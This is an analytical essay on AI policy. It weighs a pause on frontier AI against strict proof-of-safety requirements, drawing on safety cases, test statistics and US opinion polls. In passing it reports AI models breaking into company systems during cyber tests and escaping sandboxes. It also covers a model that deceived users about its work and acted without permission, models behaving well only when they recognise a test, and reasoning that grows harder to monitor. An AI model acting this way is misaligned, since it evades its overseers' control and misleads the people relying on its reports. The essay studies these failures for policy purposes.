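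Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the US drug regulator, and Carson Ezell raised more basic doubts in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought approval regulation would fit frontier AI badly if governments copied it in a simple form. One difficulty is defining the product. A pill has the same ingredients a year after approval, but other companies can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or build it into something its developer never tested. The agency in *Certified Safe* would certify only the model itself, so it would face this problem. As an example, Salvador notes that every sufficiently capable model became more capable at once when researchers found that prompting models to reason step by step improved their answers.

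Carpenter and Ezell also point out that nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the dangers of AI, and that the damage can spread far beyond the person using the product. A drug trial can compare patients who took the medicine with patients who didn't, but no trial of that sort can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Several companies may also share responsibility for one AI system. Carpenter and Ezell thought that experience with other kinds of AI regulation, along with better tests, could remove some of these obstacles, and they didn't rule out approval. This suggests that campaigners who ask for strict approval first may be asking for it too early.

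### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A regulator can err by letting a dangerous model onto the market or by keeping a safe one off it. How often it makes each mistake depends partly on the burden of proof.

In an invented example, 90 of 100 models are safe and 10 are dangerous. Of the safe models, 50 clearly pass the tests and 40 get inconclusive results. Of the dangerous ones, 4 clearly fail, 5 get inconclusive results and 1 passes by mistake.

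| | Company must show safety | State must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the market | 51 | 96 |
| Dangerous models on the market | 1 | 6 |
| Safe models kept off | 40 | 0 |

The tests are equally good in both columns. Putting the burden on the company keeps out five more dangerous models, but also 40 more safe ones. The stricter rule is therefore better if a wrongful approval does more than eight times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. People who think a dangerous model could kill everyone will think this condition is easily met, but people who expect ordinary accidents and hope for new medicines may not.

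Better tests would reduce both kinds of mistake and make the burden of proof matter less. If every result were inconclusive, the regulator would refuse all 100 models under a rule requiring proof of safety and approve all 100 under a rule requiring proof of danger. So the effect of Clare's proposal depends heavily on how much developers can show about their models' safety.

### Safety cases

The document that would contain the proof is usually called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so a developer wouldn't have to show that nothing could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe for translation may not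 be safe to leave running unsupervised with internet access.

A safety case divides one main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. A developer might claim that its engineers can use a new model for programming without serious harm to anyone outside the company. It could list the ways such harm might happen, then argue that the model is incapable of some and that security measures would prevent the rest. Test results and security records would support each part of the argument. A critic could challenge a specific step, perhaps by pointing out a kind of harm missing from the list.

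Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Salvador cites as a model, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- the model isn't capable of causing the harm
- the measures around it would prevent the harm even if it tried
- it could cause the harm but can be trusted not to
- other AI systems, which people have reason to trust, judge it to be safe

Incapability is the easiest of these to show. AISI, the British government's institute for testing advanced AI, considered that the models available when it began its work on safety cases lacked the abilities needed for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Capability tests could therefore be enough to rule out those risks. But this argument gets weaker as models improve. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence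 that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which misuse could do severe damage. If Astra reaches that level, OpenAI could no longer rely on incapability to rule out that kind of harm.

The second argument depends on the security measures holding. Developers test models in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from other systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes from a breach that July that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now adds further layers, including monitors that watch for dangerous actions, and has its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox. Several imperfect barriers can give good protection if they fail for different reasons, but much less if the same capable model can find a way past all of them.

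The third argument requires a developer to show that the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developers intend. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and so depends heavily on containment during training. The fourth argument relies on advice from an AI system, so somebody still has to show that this system is trustworthy. This argument may still become common, since Help Net Security reported that OpenAI expected models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

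Researchers have tried to write such cases for the hardest risks. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* sketches a case that a model is not scheming, meaning hiding its real aims from its developers. Its writers, who included people from AISI, METR and two other research groups, thought the sketch lacked details crucial to a strong case. This is some evidence that the format works but the content is unfinished.

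### How much a clean test record proves

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials, and in each one the model has the same unknown probability *p* of a serious failure. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

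(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a model completes 1,000 trials without failing, its developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails.

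Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the failure. If people gave the model 10 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 1,000 daily failures. This might be acceptable for wrong answers about train times but not for attacks on other people's computers. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion trials without a failure. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer explains that a problem can be too rare to appear in tests but still common enough to occur once the model is in use.

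A developer can easily test a model on 30,000 short questions. If each trial were a programming task that took a day, running 30,000 of them would take a month with 1,000 copies of the model working in parallel, and somebody would then have to check the records for failures. If the checkers missed half of the failures, the developer would need twice as many trials.

The formula also applies only if the trials are independent, and often they aren't. A developer might write 300 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the test is closer to 300 independent trials than 30,000, and the upper bound rises to 1%. A low average failure rate is also weak evidence of how well a model resists deliberate misuse, because a criminal will keep trying prompts until one works rather than choosing them at random.

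Above all, the trials have to resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that July in which they didn't. OpenAI had given some staff a model built to work on long tasks, and the model failed in ways that its pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that followed whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It found that when the model did better on the new tests, it also behaved more safely in use. This suggests that developers can improve their tests, though OpenAI needed the real failures to write these ones.

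### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from ordinary work may behave better in the test, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Training might have rewarded cautious behaviour in situations that look like tests, and that caution might not carry over to other situations.

Suppose a model passes all 30,000 trials in the earlier calculation but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the clean record is no evidence about real use. The developer usually doesn't know what percentage the model recognises. The problem may also be worst for the most serious dangers, because it is hard to test realistically whether a model would do enormous damage without giving it the chance to do so.

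The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was advising developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set limits beyond which such recognition would block further progress. One way to check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI also advised against showing that reasoning to the automated graders that score a model's work in training. Otherwise training could reward reasoning that looks acceptable, and the model might learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see.

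But this evidence seems to be getting weaker. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Three safety researchers, whom OpenAI had dismissed for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, warned its board that human supervisors might become unable to read such reasoning. An OpenAI research manager replied that he fully agreed with their recommendations on this subject. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has itself found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

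Outside researchers have begun to check some of this. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four independent groups. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their safeguards, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. This is better than relying on tests alone, because evidence from training and real use could expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Apollo's conclusions are unlikely to appear before 2027.

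### Danger before release

The clearest failures of 2026 happened during testing, and they involved several developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, Google and Meta also reported that models had escaped from test environments that year.

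A checkpoint only at release would not have prevented these incidents, and it could make them more common. A company that has to prove its model safe must find out how much damage the model can do, so it will run more evaluations of this kind. A release rule might help indirectly by giving companies a stronger reason to secure their laboratories, if they expected the regulator to hold a breach against them.

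A checkpoint before training could have made secure test facilities a condition of going ahead. Salvador's scheme requires such facilities, along with protected environments for dangerous experiments. But the checkpoint would have prevented the breaches only if government inspectors had found weaknesses that the companies' own security staff had missed, and it is not certain that they would have.

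OpenAI's experience with the long-running model raises a different problem, which is that some of the evidence may come only from use, so nobody can collect all of it beforehand. An official relying on the tests in use at the time would probably have approved the model for staff. OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment, in which a company widens access gradually and corrects problems as they appear. An approval regime could also widen access gradually by licensing small trials first, as drug regulators do. Small trials limit the harm when it grows with the number of users, but a model able to break into other companies' computers could do serious damage in a single trial.

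OpenAI has since moved its own requirements earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. OpenAI's aspiration is for the documentation to amount to full safety cases, but it doubts that these could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

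卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the procedure. A second member of staff writes a dissenting report on each safety case, looking for gaps, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond in time to a high-priority safety alert during training, the run pauses automatically. The dissenting report partly answers the objection, raised in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, that asking people to argue for safety encourages them to reason towards the conclusion they want.

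The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment and another before it moved to outside users. An approval regime would have nearly the same checkpoints, but OpenAI judges its own evidence. The new outside assessors only partly address this weakness. They cannot stop a release, and Zvi argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. OpenAI can also ask them to leave confidential information out of their reports, though it cannot ask them to omit a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

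The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* gives a reason to doubt that procedures will be enough. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn because he thought AI companies weren't nearly careful enough and OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next. He wanted overlapping protections like those in nuclear power plants, and doubted that new rules alone would produce them. His view deserves some weight because he saw the process from inside, but it is one person's judgement, and OpenAI says it keeps improving its practices.

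### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It was also more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

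This is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release. It also shows that tests are much better at finding danger than at establishing safety. Finding repeated deception is enough to justify holding a model back, but finding none would leave all the doubts about rare failures and about models recognising when they are being tested. A law that stops a model when tests reveal a specified danger is therefore practical today, but stopping every model until tests establish its safety is a much more demanding requirement.

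The decision was also fairly easy for OpenAI. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a new product to sell. According to Zvi, Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so there were both commercial and safety reasons for the decision. A model that customers wanted but OpenAI's safety staff distrusted would be a better test of the company.

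OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the underlying model, and hoped to give it more reinforcement learning and use it in later versions of GPT-6. The extra training may well correct the faults. But a developer that keeps revising and retesting also gets more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a regulator requires 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, and a developer tests 20 successive versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The regulator would therefore need to know about the versions that failed as well as the one the company submitted.

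### When a proof requirement amounts to a pause

Developers can already meet some possible requirements. They can document their tests and security measures, report dangerous capabilities and show that a model behaves no worse than the previous one. If the law requires this, most models will eventually pass, perhaps after delays. OpenAI accepts that its own requirements slow its releases. After the Hugging Face breach, it also stopped many experiments until their computing environments met new security standards. Help Net Security reported that some had restarted by mid-August while others were still waiting. If companies can meet a standard through more engineering, they will probably stop for a while and then continue.

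Developers can't yet show that a highly capable model will almost never fail catastrophically, or that it behaves the same way whether or not it recognises that it's being tested. If the law requires companies to prove these things, no such model will pass. The consequences depend on the stage at which the law requires the proof.

| Checkpoint | If no developer can meet the standard | Incidents like those of July 2026 |
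|---|---|---|
| Before training | Nobody may train a model above the threshold | Covered, if the conditions include secure testing |
| Before internal deployment | Training and testing continue, but staff can't use the new models for their work | Not covered, unless the law counts testing as deployment |
| Before release | Training, testing and internal use all continue | Not covered |

A safety standard would amount to the pause that campaigners have asked for only if it applied before training and no developer could meet it. The pause would last until researchers, working only with existing models, found better ways to prove safety. If the same standard applied only at release, AI development would mostly continue, though the public might think it had paused.

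OpenAI's proposal, which InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026, shows how hard it is to set such a standard. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed each capability threshold, and the first criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the models. This would in effect be a conditional pause, but the proposal does not settle how it would be enforced. The thresholds would be defined partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* had earlier reported the company's call for international standards that would define what counts as high-quality evidence. Until that definition exists, companies and campaigners cannot know whether a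 proof requirement would delay the next model by a month or prohibit it.

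## Opinion surveys

Clare's claim that safety requirements are easier to win than a pause is partly a claim about voters. Pollsters have asked Americans about both ideas many times since 2023, and the results look inconsistent. In some polls two-thirds of people support a pause, while in others only about a fifth choose one.

Most of the difference comes from how the pollsters asked the question. People who rate each policy separately can support both a pause and safety requirements, so ratings measure how many people would accept a pause. A forced-choice question measures how many would prefer a pause to the alternative. Campaigners need to know both, because Congress might consider a pause bill by itself or alongside a milder one.

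### Relative support for a pause

The most direct comparison comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to deploying AI, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023). On 10 and 11 June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters online. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions, which made voters choose between two of these three approaches at a time:

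- **No regulation:** users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and companies that make AI models would face no additional rules.
- **Regulatory guardrails:** companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including guardrails to prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
- **Ban:** building systems more powerful than existing ones would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proved that they would be safe.

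| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |

The parties differed little. Offered guardrails as the alternative, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban.

Because 63% and 66% add up to 129%, at least 29% of voters must have preferred the ban to no regulation and guardrails to the ban, which makes a pause their second choice. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) similarly interprets the ban's lead over no regulation more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

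The institute's questions about data centres support that interpretation. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban new ones from their community and 21% preferred to allow them. When the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and transparency rules, with protections for workers, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to allow the data centres.

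Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell much further when guardrails were available, from 63% to 21%. That ban kept only a third of its supporters, while the data-centre ban kept two-thirds. One likely reason is that data centres use land and electricity whatever rules their AI systems follow, so guardrails don't address all of the neighbours' objections.

The 66% to 21% result is weaker evidence for Clare's proposal than it looks. The "ban" was a conditional pause that would end once research had proved more powerful systems safe, and few pause campaigners would have chosen to call it a ban. The guardrails were also milder than what Clare wanted, because companies would have to take safety measures but wouldn't have to prove anything before releasing a model. The question also implied that companies know how to prevent AI from evading human control. Voters who believed this had little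 reason to want a ban as well, and they might have answered differently if they had known that developers can't yet show they can do this.

A better test would ask people to choose between two policies with the same standard of proof. One would forbid companies from building more powerful models until they could show the models would be safe, and the other would let companies build the models but not release them without that evidence. None of these pollsters offered that choice.

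The voters the institute surveyed answered a similar question very differently. 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that developers should hold off on smarter-than-human AI "until they can demonstrate they can control them", which is also a conditional pause. At least 48% of the sample must have both agreed with this statement and chosen guardrails over the ban.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. A ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would take effect at once, while a rule about AI smarter than humans may have seemed to concern the distant future. Agreeing with the statement also didn't require voters to give up another policy. But the difference suggests that support for a pause depends a lot on which systems it would cover.

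Quinnipiac University, which doesn't campaign on AI, asked about the pace of development instead. It surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, as reported by 최, in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a question with four options for what US companies should do, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists all four results:

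| What companies should do | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Slow down for the same purpose | 47% |
| Continue at the current pace | 14% |
| Speed up | 5% |

In the same poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The 86% is not directly comparable with the 30% who chose a pause, because people gave a yes-or-no opinion on the standards but had to choose one of four speeds for AI development, and many of those who chose to slow down might also have accepted a halt.

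The four results show roughly how a vote between stopping and slowing would go. People who chose the current pace or a faster one would presumably rather slow down than stop. If so, slowing would beat stopping by 66% to 30%. A vote between stopping and continuing at the current pace is harder to predict because it would depend on the 47% who chose slowing. The AI Policy Institute's 63% to 17% result suggests that many of them would choose to stop.

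A third pollster found less support for stopping. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS between 16 and 18 September 2026, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that "very few" thought AI should stop completely. Most preferred to slow it down, because they thought the United States had to compete with China and hoped for medical discoveries. But most pause campaigners ask for less than a complete stop. Quinnipiac's option covered only powerful systems and set a condition for ending the halt, which probably made it easier to accept.

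When people can choose a milder restriction, between a fifth and a third still prefer a conditional pause, and most of the rest prefer the milder restriction. This supports Clare's view that requirements are more popular than a pause, although the polls tested guardrails and slower development rather than the strict rule Clare had in mind.

### Absolute support for a pause

People may support a policy even if they would choose a different one when made to pick between the two. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. It told them that some experts had proposed a temporary pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on developing AI that can outperform people at most tasks. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% unsure.

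Verasight asked about safety requirements in a separate survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 11% opposed it. That is 22 points more than supported a pause in the first survey, but only the first survey's results include unsure people. Excluding them raises support for a pause to 67 ÷ (67 + 16), or about 81%, and narrows the gap to about 8 points. This assumes that unsure people would have divided in the same way as everyone else. Opinion may also have changed in the more than ten months between the surveys.

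An earlier comparison gives a similar result. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. It also asked whether the government should regulate AI the way the FDA regulates medicines, and estimated that 70% would say yes, 21% no and 9% didn't know. Among those who took a side, estimated support was 67% for a pause and 77% for regulation.

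The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, had its pollster, Bryson Gillette, ask the same people about both regulation and a pause. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven.

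| Survey | Support for a pause | Support for requirements or regulation | Leaving out people who took no side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 51% | 70% | 67% and 77% |
| Verasight, 2025 (pause) and Verasight, 2026 (review) | 67% | 89% | 80% and 89% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Just under two-thirds | Nearly three-quarters | Not calculated |

The three comparisons suggest that requirements are roughly 10 points more popular than a pause when people rate each separately, which is a real but fairly small advantage. The Future of Life Institute's result is especially useful because the institute would presumably have liked the pause to do better.

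In the institute's survey, a pause ranked highest among people in households earning under $50,000, people who said they knew nothing about AI, and people who scored badly on a test of what AI can already do. It was the second most popular approach in each of these groups, but it didn't reach the top three among college graduates or people with high scores, who preferred regulation like that of medicines. Learning more about AI might therefore move people towards requirements, but the groups also differ in income, education and age, any of which could explain the pattern.

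Two other results suggest that support for a pause has not fallen. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that the ban won by 48% to 18%. By June 2026, the ban led by 63% to 17%. Support for no regulation hardly changed, so the ban seems to have gained mostly from people who had been unsure.

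In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Because the question covered both measures, the result doesn't show how many people would support the temporary halt without the ban.

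Together, the ratings show that most Americans say they would accept a temporary or conditional pause. Based on these figures, advocates would be wrong to tell politicians that the public opposes one.

### Support for strict requirements

The polls on requirements describe rules of very different strength. The question closest to Clare's wording is in the Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 adults, including 1,700 registered voters, from 6 to 11 September 2025. The survey asked whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Demand Progress, an advocacy group that wants more government oversight of AI companies, reported in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) that 79% of voters said yes.

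Support for safety requirements doesn't seem to fall much when a regulator can refuse to approve a system. In the January 2025 poll that Transformer reported, 73% of 1,228 respondents chose safety mandates combined with approval by a government board before deployment, and 7% chose no regulation. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, voters preferred a formal review before wide release, similar to the review of new drugs, by 68% to 20% over the government mostly letting companies test their own models. In Verasight's 2026 survey, 80% wanted the federal government to have the authority to block a system found to pose a risk, compared with 89% who supported independent review.

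The blocking power in Verasight's survey would still leave the burden of proof with the government, because officials could block a model only after finding a risk. People who want the government to block dangerous models may not want it to block every model that nobody can show is safe.

None of these questions mentioned that a strict requirement might stop new releases for years. Several pollsters did mention slower development, with mixed results. Besides Quinnipiac's 86%, Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But Demand Progress found only 57% in favour of more government oversight if it meant slower progress. A rule that no company could meet would require a bigger sacrifice than a delay, so support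 for it might be closer to support for a pause, whatever people say about requirements in general.

### What the wording can do

In 2023 Monmouth University also asked about an FDA-style regulator for AI. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* reports that 55% were in favour, 15 points fewer than Rethink Priorities had found. YouGov found between 58% and 61% support for a pause that year. YouGov's and Monmouth's figures together suggest that a pause was more popular than an FDA for AI, but Rethink Priorities' figures showed the opposite. A 10-point difference between policies means little if it comes from separate surveys with different wording.

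The same problem affects questions about pace. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of adults held that view in an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026. The figure was only half of voters in a September poll described in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). It was 64% of adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Opinion may have shifted in those months, but differences in the questions and in the people surveyed are a likelier explanation, since the lowest figure came between the other two.

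Support for a policy also seems to be lower when people hear the case against it. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute told voters that critics feared government safety testing would slow American AI and give officials too much influence over private companies, and 59% supported the testing. When it asked about a bill requiring safety tests before release, again with arguments from both sides, 71% were in favor. Verasight found 89% support for independent review, but its question included no counterarguments. The policies and answer options differed too, so the arguments can't explain the whole difference. But the AI Policy Institute's questions are probably a better guide to how people would feel after the industry had campaigned against a bill. Verasight's question about a pause didn't include counterarguments either, so the 67% support it found might also fall in a real campaign.

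Another source of error is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, especially when they know little about the subject. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was that group's most popular approach. At least a few of them must have supported both. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) mentions a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with its advance. Those two opinions are compatible, but they suggest different policies, and a campaign could quote whichever it liked.

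Agreement bias may have inflated the 82% who agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans before they can control it. A pollster could estimate the effect by asking half the sample whether they agreed with the opposite statement. A forced choice mostly avoids this problem, because people can't agree with both options, but the result depends heavily on how the pollster describes each one. For example, "ban" and "illegal" sound harsher than "guardrails".

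A survey's sponsor usually decides how the questions describe a policy. Some supporters of the AI Policy Institute's work want legislation. In its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), a lobbyist at the AI Policy Network uses polling to argue that the country needs an AI law now. In the Bullfinch results, the question about proving safety comes after one about AI that blackmails users or helps develop weapons of mass destruction. If people answered in that order, they had just been thinking about the worst cases. This doesn't make the results false, but a sponsor's interest is a good reason to read the questions before relying on the headline.

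The AI Policy Institute's question about a ban and Verasight's question about a pause also didn't specify whether other countries would stop too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China. People who supported a pause while imagining a treaty might oppose a pause that applied only to American companies. These figures also don't show how many people would support the treaty that some pause campaigns want.

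### How much people care and whether politicians listen

In Verasight's surveys, 36% of adults strongly favoured a temporary pause and 53% strongly supported independent review, so support for requirements was also more intense. But people who strongly support a policy in a survey won't necessarily change their vote, give money or write to a senator for it. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't show that AI was a priority for them. The November 2026 exit poll at least questioned people who had just voted.

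Many people also have no settled view on the details. When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a particular model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Such people may sincerely support safety reviews but have no opinion about the choices that determine how strict a review is, such as who does the testing and what happens if the results are inconclusive. Lobbyists and legislators can settle those questions without worrying much about how voters will react.

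So far, national politicians have not closely followed the majorities for either demand. The day before Quinnipiac published its poll, President Trump announced an agreement in which AI companies accepted voluntary safety measures, with no new binding federal rules. In the January 2025 poll, the ban and the approval board each had more support than no regulation, at a time when many figures in his new administration wanted less regulation. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that possible Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question of Sanders's pause.

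Politicians moved further on data centres. Axios reported that most Democrats asked in late 2025 about Sanders's proposed moratorium rejected it, but that by August 2026 candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses. Some Republicans worried that anger over data centres could hurt them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their area, up from 65% in March. That majority is only slightly larger than the 67% who favoured a temporary AI pause in Verasight's survey, so its size probably doesn't explain why politicians moved further on data centres. A data centre affects particular places, where residents can organise and candidates can lose votes, while the risks of a frontier model are spread over everyone.

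Polls are of limited use for the break-even calculation, which depends on how many times likelier a requirement is to become law than a pause. In the AI Policy Institute's forced choice, guardrails got about three times as many votes as the ban. When people rated the policies separately, requirements had at most 1.4 times as much support as a pause. In the invented example, where a pause removed 2.5 times as much risk, the forced-choice ratio would favour the requirement campaign and the separate ratings would favour the pause campaign. But neither ratio measures the policies' relative chances of becoming law, because a bill that 67% of people support doesn't have a 67% chance of passing. Polls also can't show whether the demand for a pause makes people more or less willing to support requirements. Testing that would take randomised experiments.

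## Experiments on radical and moderate demands

Some readers of Clare's post thought advocates could run both campaigns. PauseAI would take the extreme position, and people asking for strict regulation would look moderate beside it. In the break-even example, the pause campaign matches the requirement campaign if it raises the requirement's chance of becoming law by 10 percentage points. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but researchers have run experiments on other movements.

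### How one group affects opinion of another

Radical groups can help moderate ones by contrast or hurt them by association, which are called positive and negative radical flank effects. The term goes back to the sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied the 1960s funding of American civil rights organisations. According to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations when more radical ones were active. But it's hard to tell from funding records whether radicals caused the moderates' gains, since a group may turn to radical tactics because the moderates are already winning. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads about a radical group.

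*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. The researchers varied whether the group wanted better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. They separately varied whether its activists marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood on streets and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate group and rated their support for it.

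The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the moderate one was to phase it out of cars and buildings over 15 years. The radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

| What participants first read about | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
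|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the second. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A shift of that size would raise support for a policy from 60% to about 65%.

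### Demands without disruption

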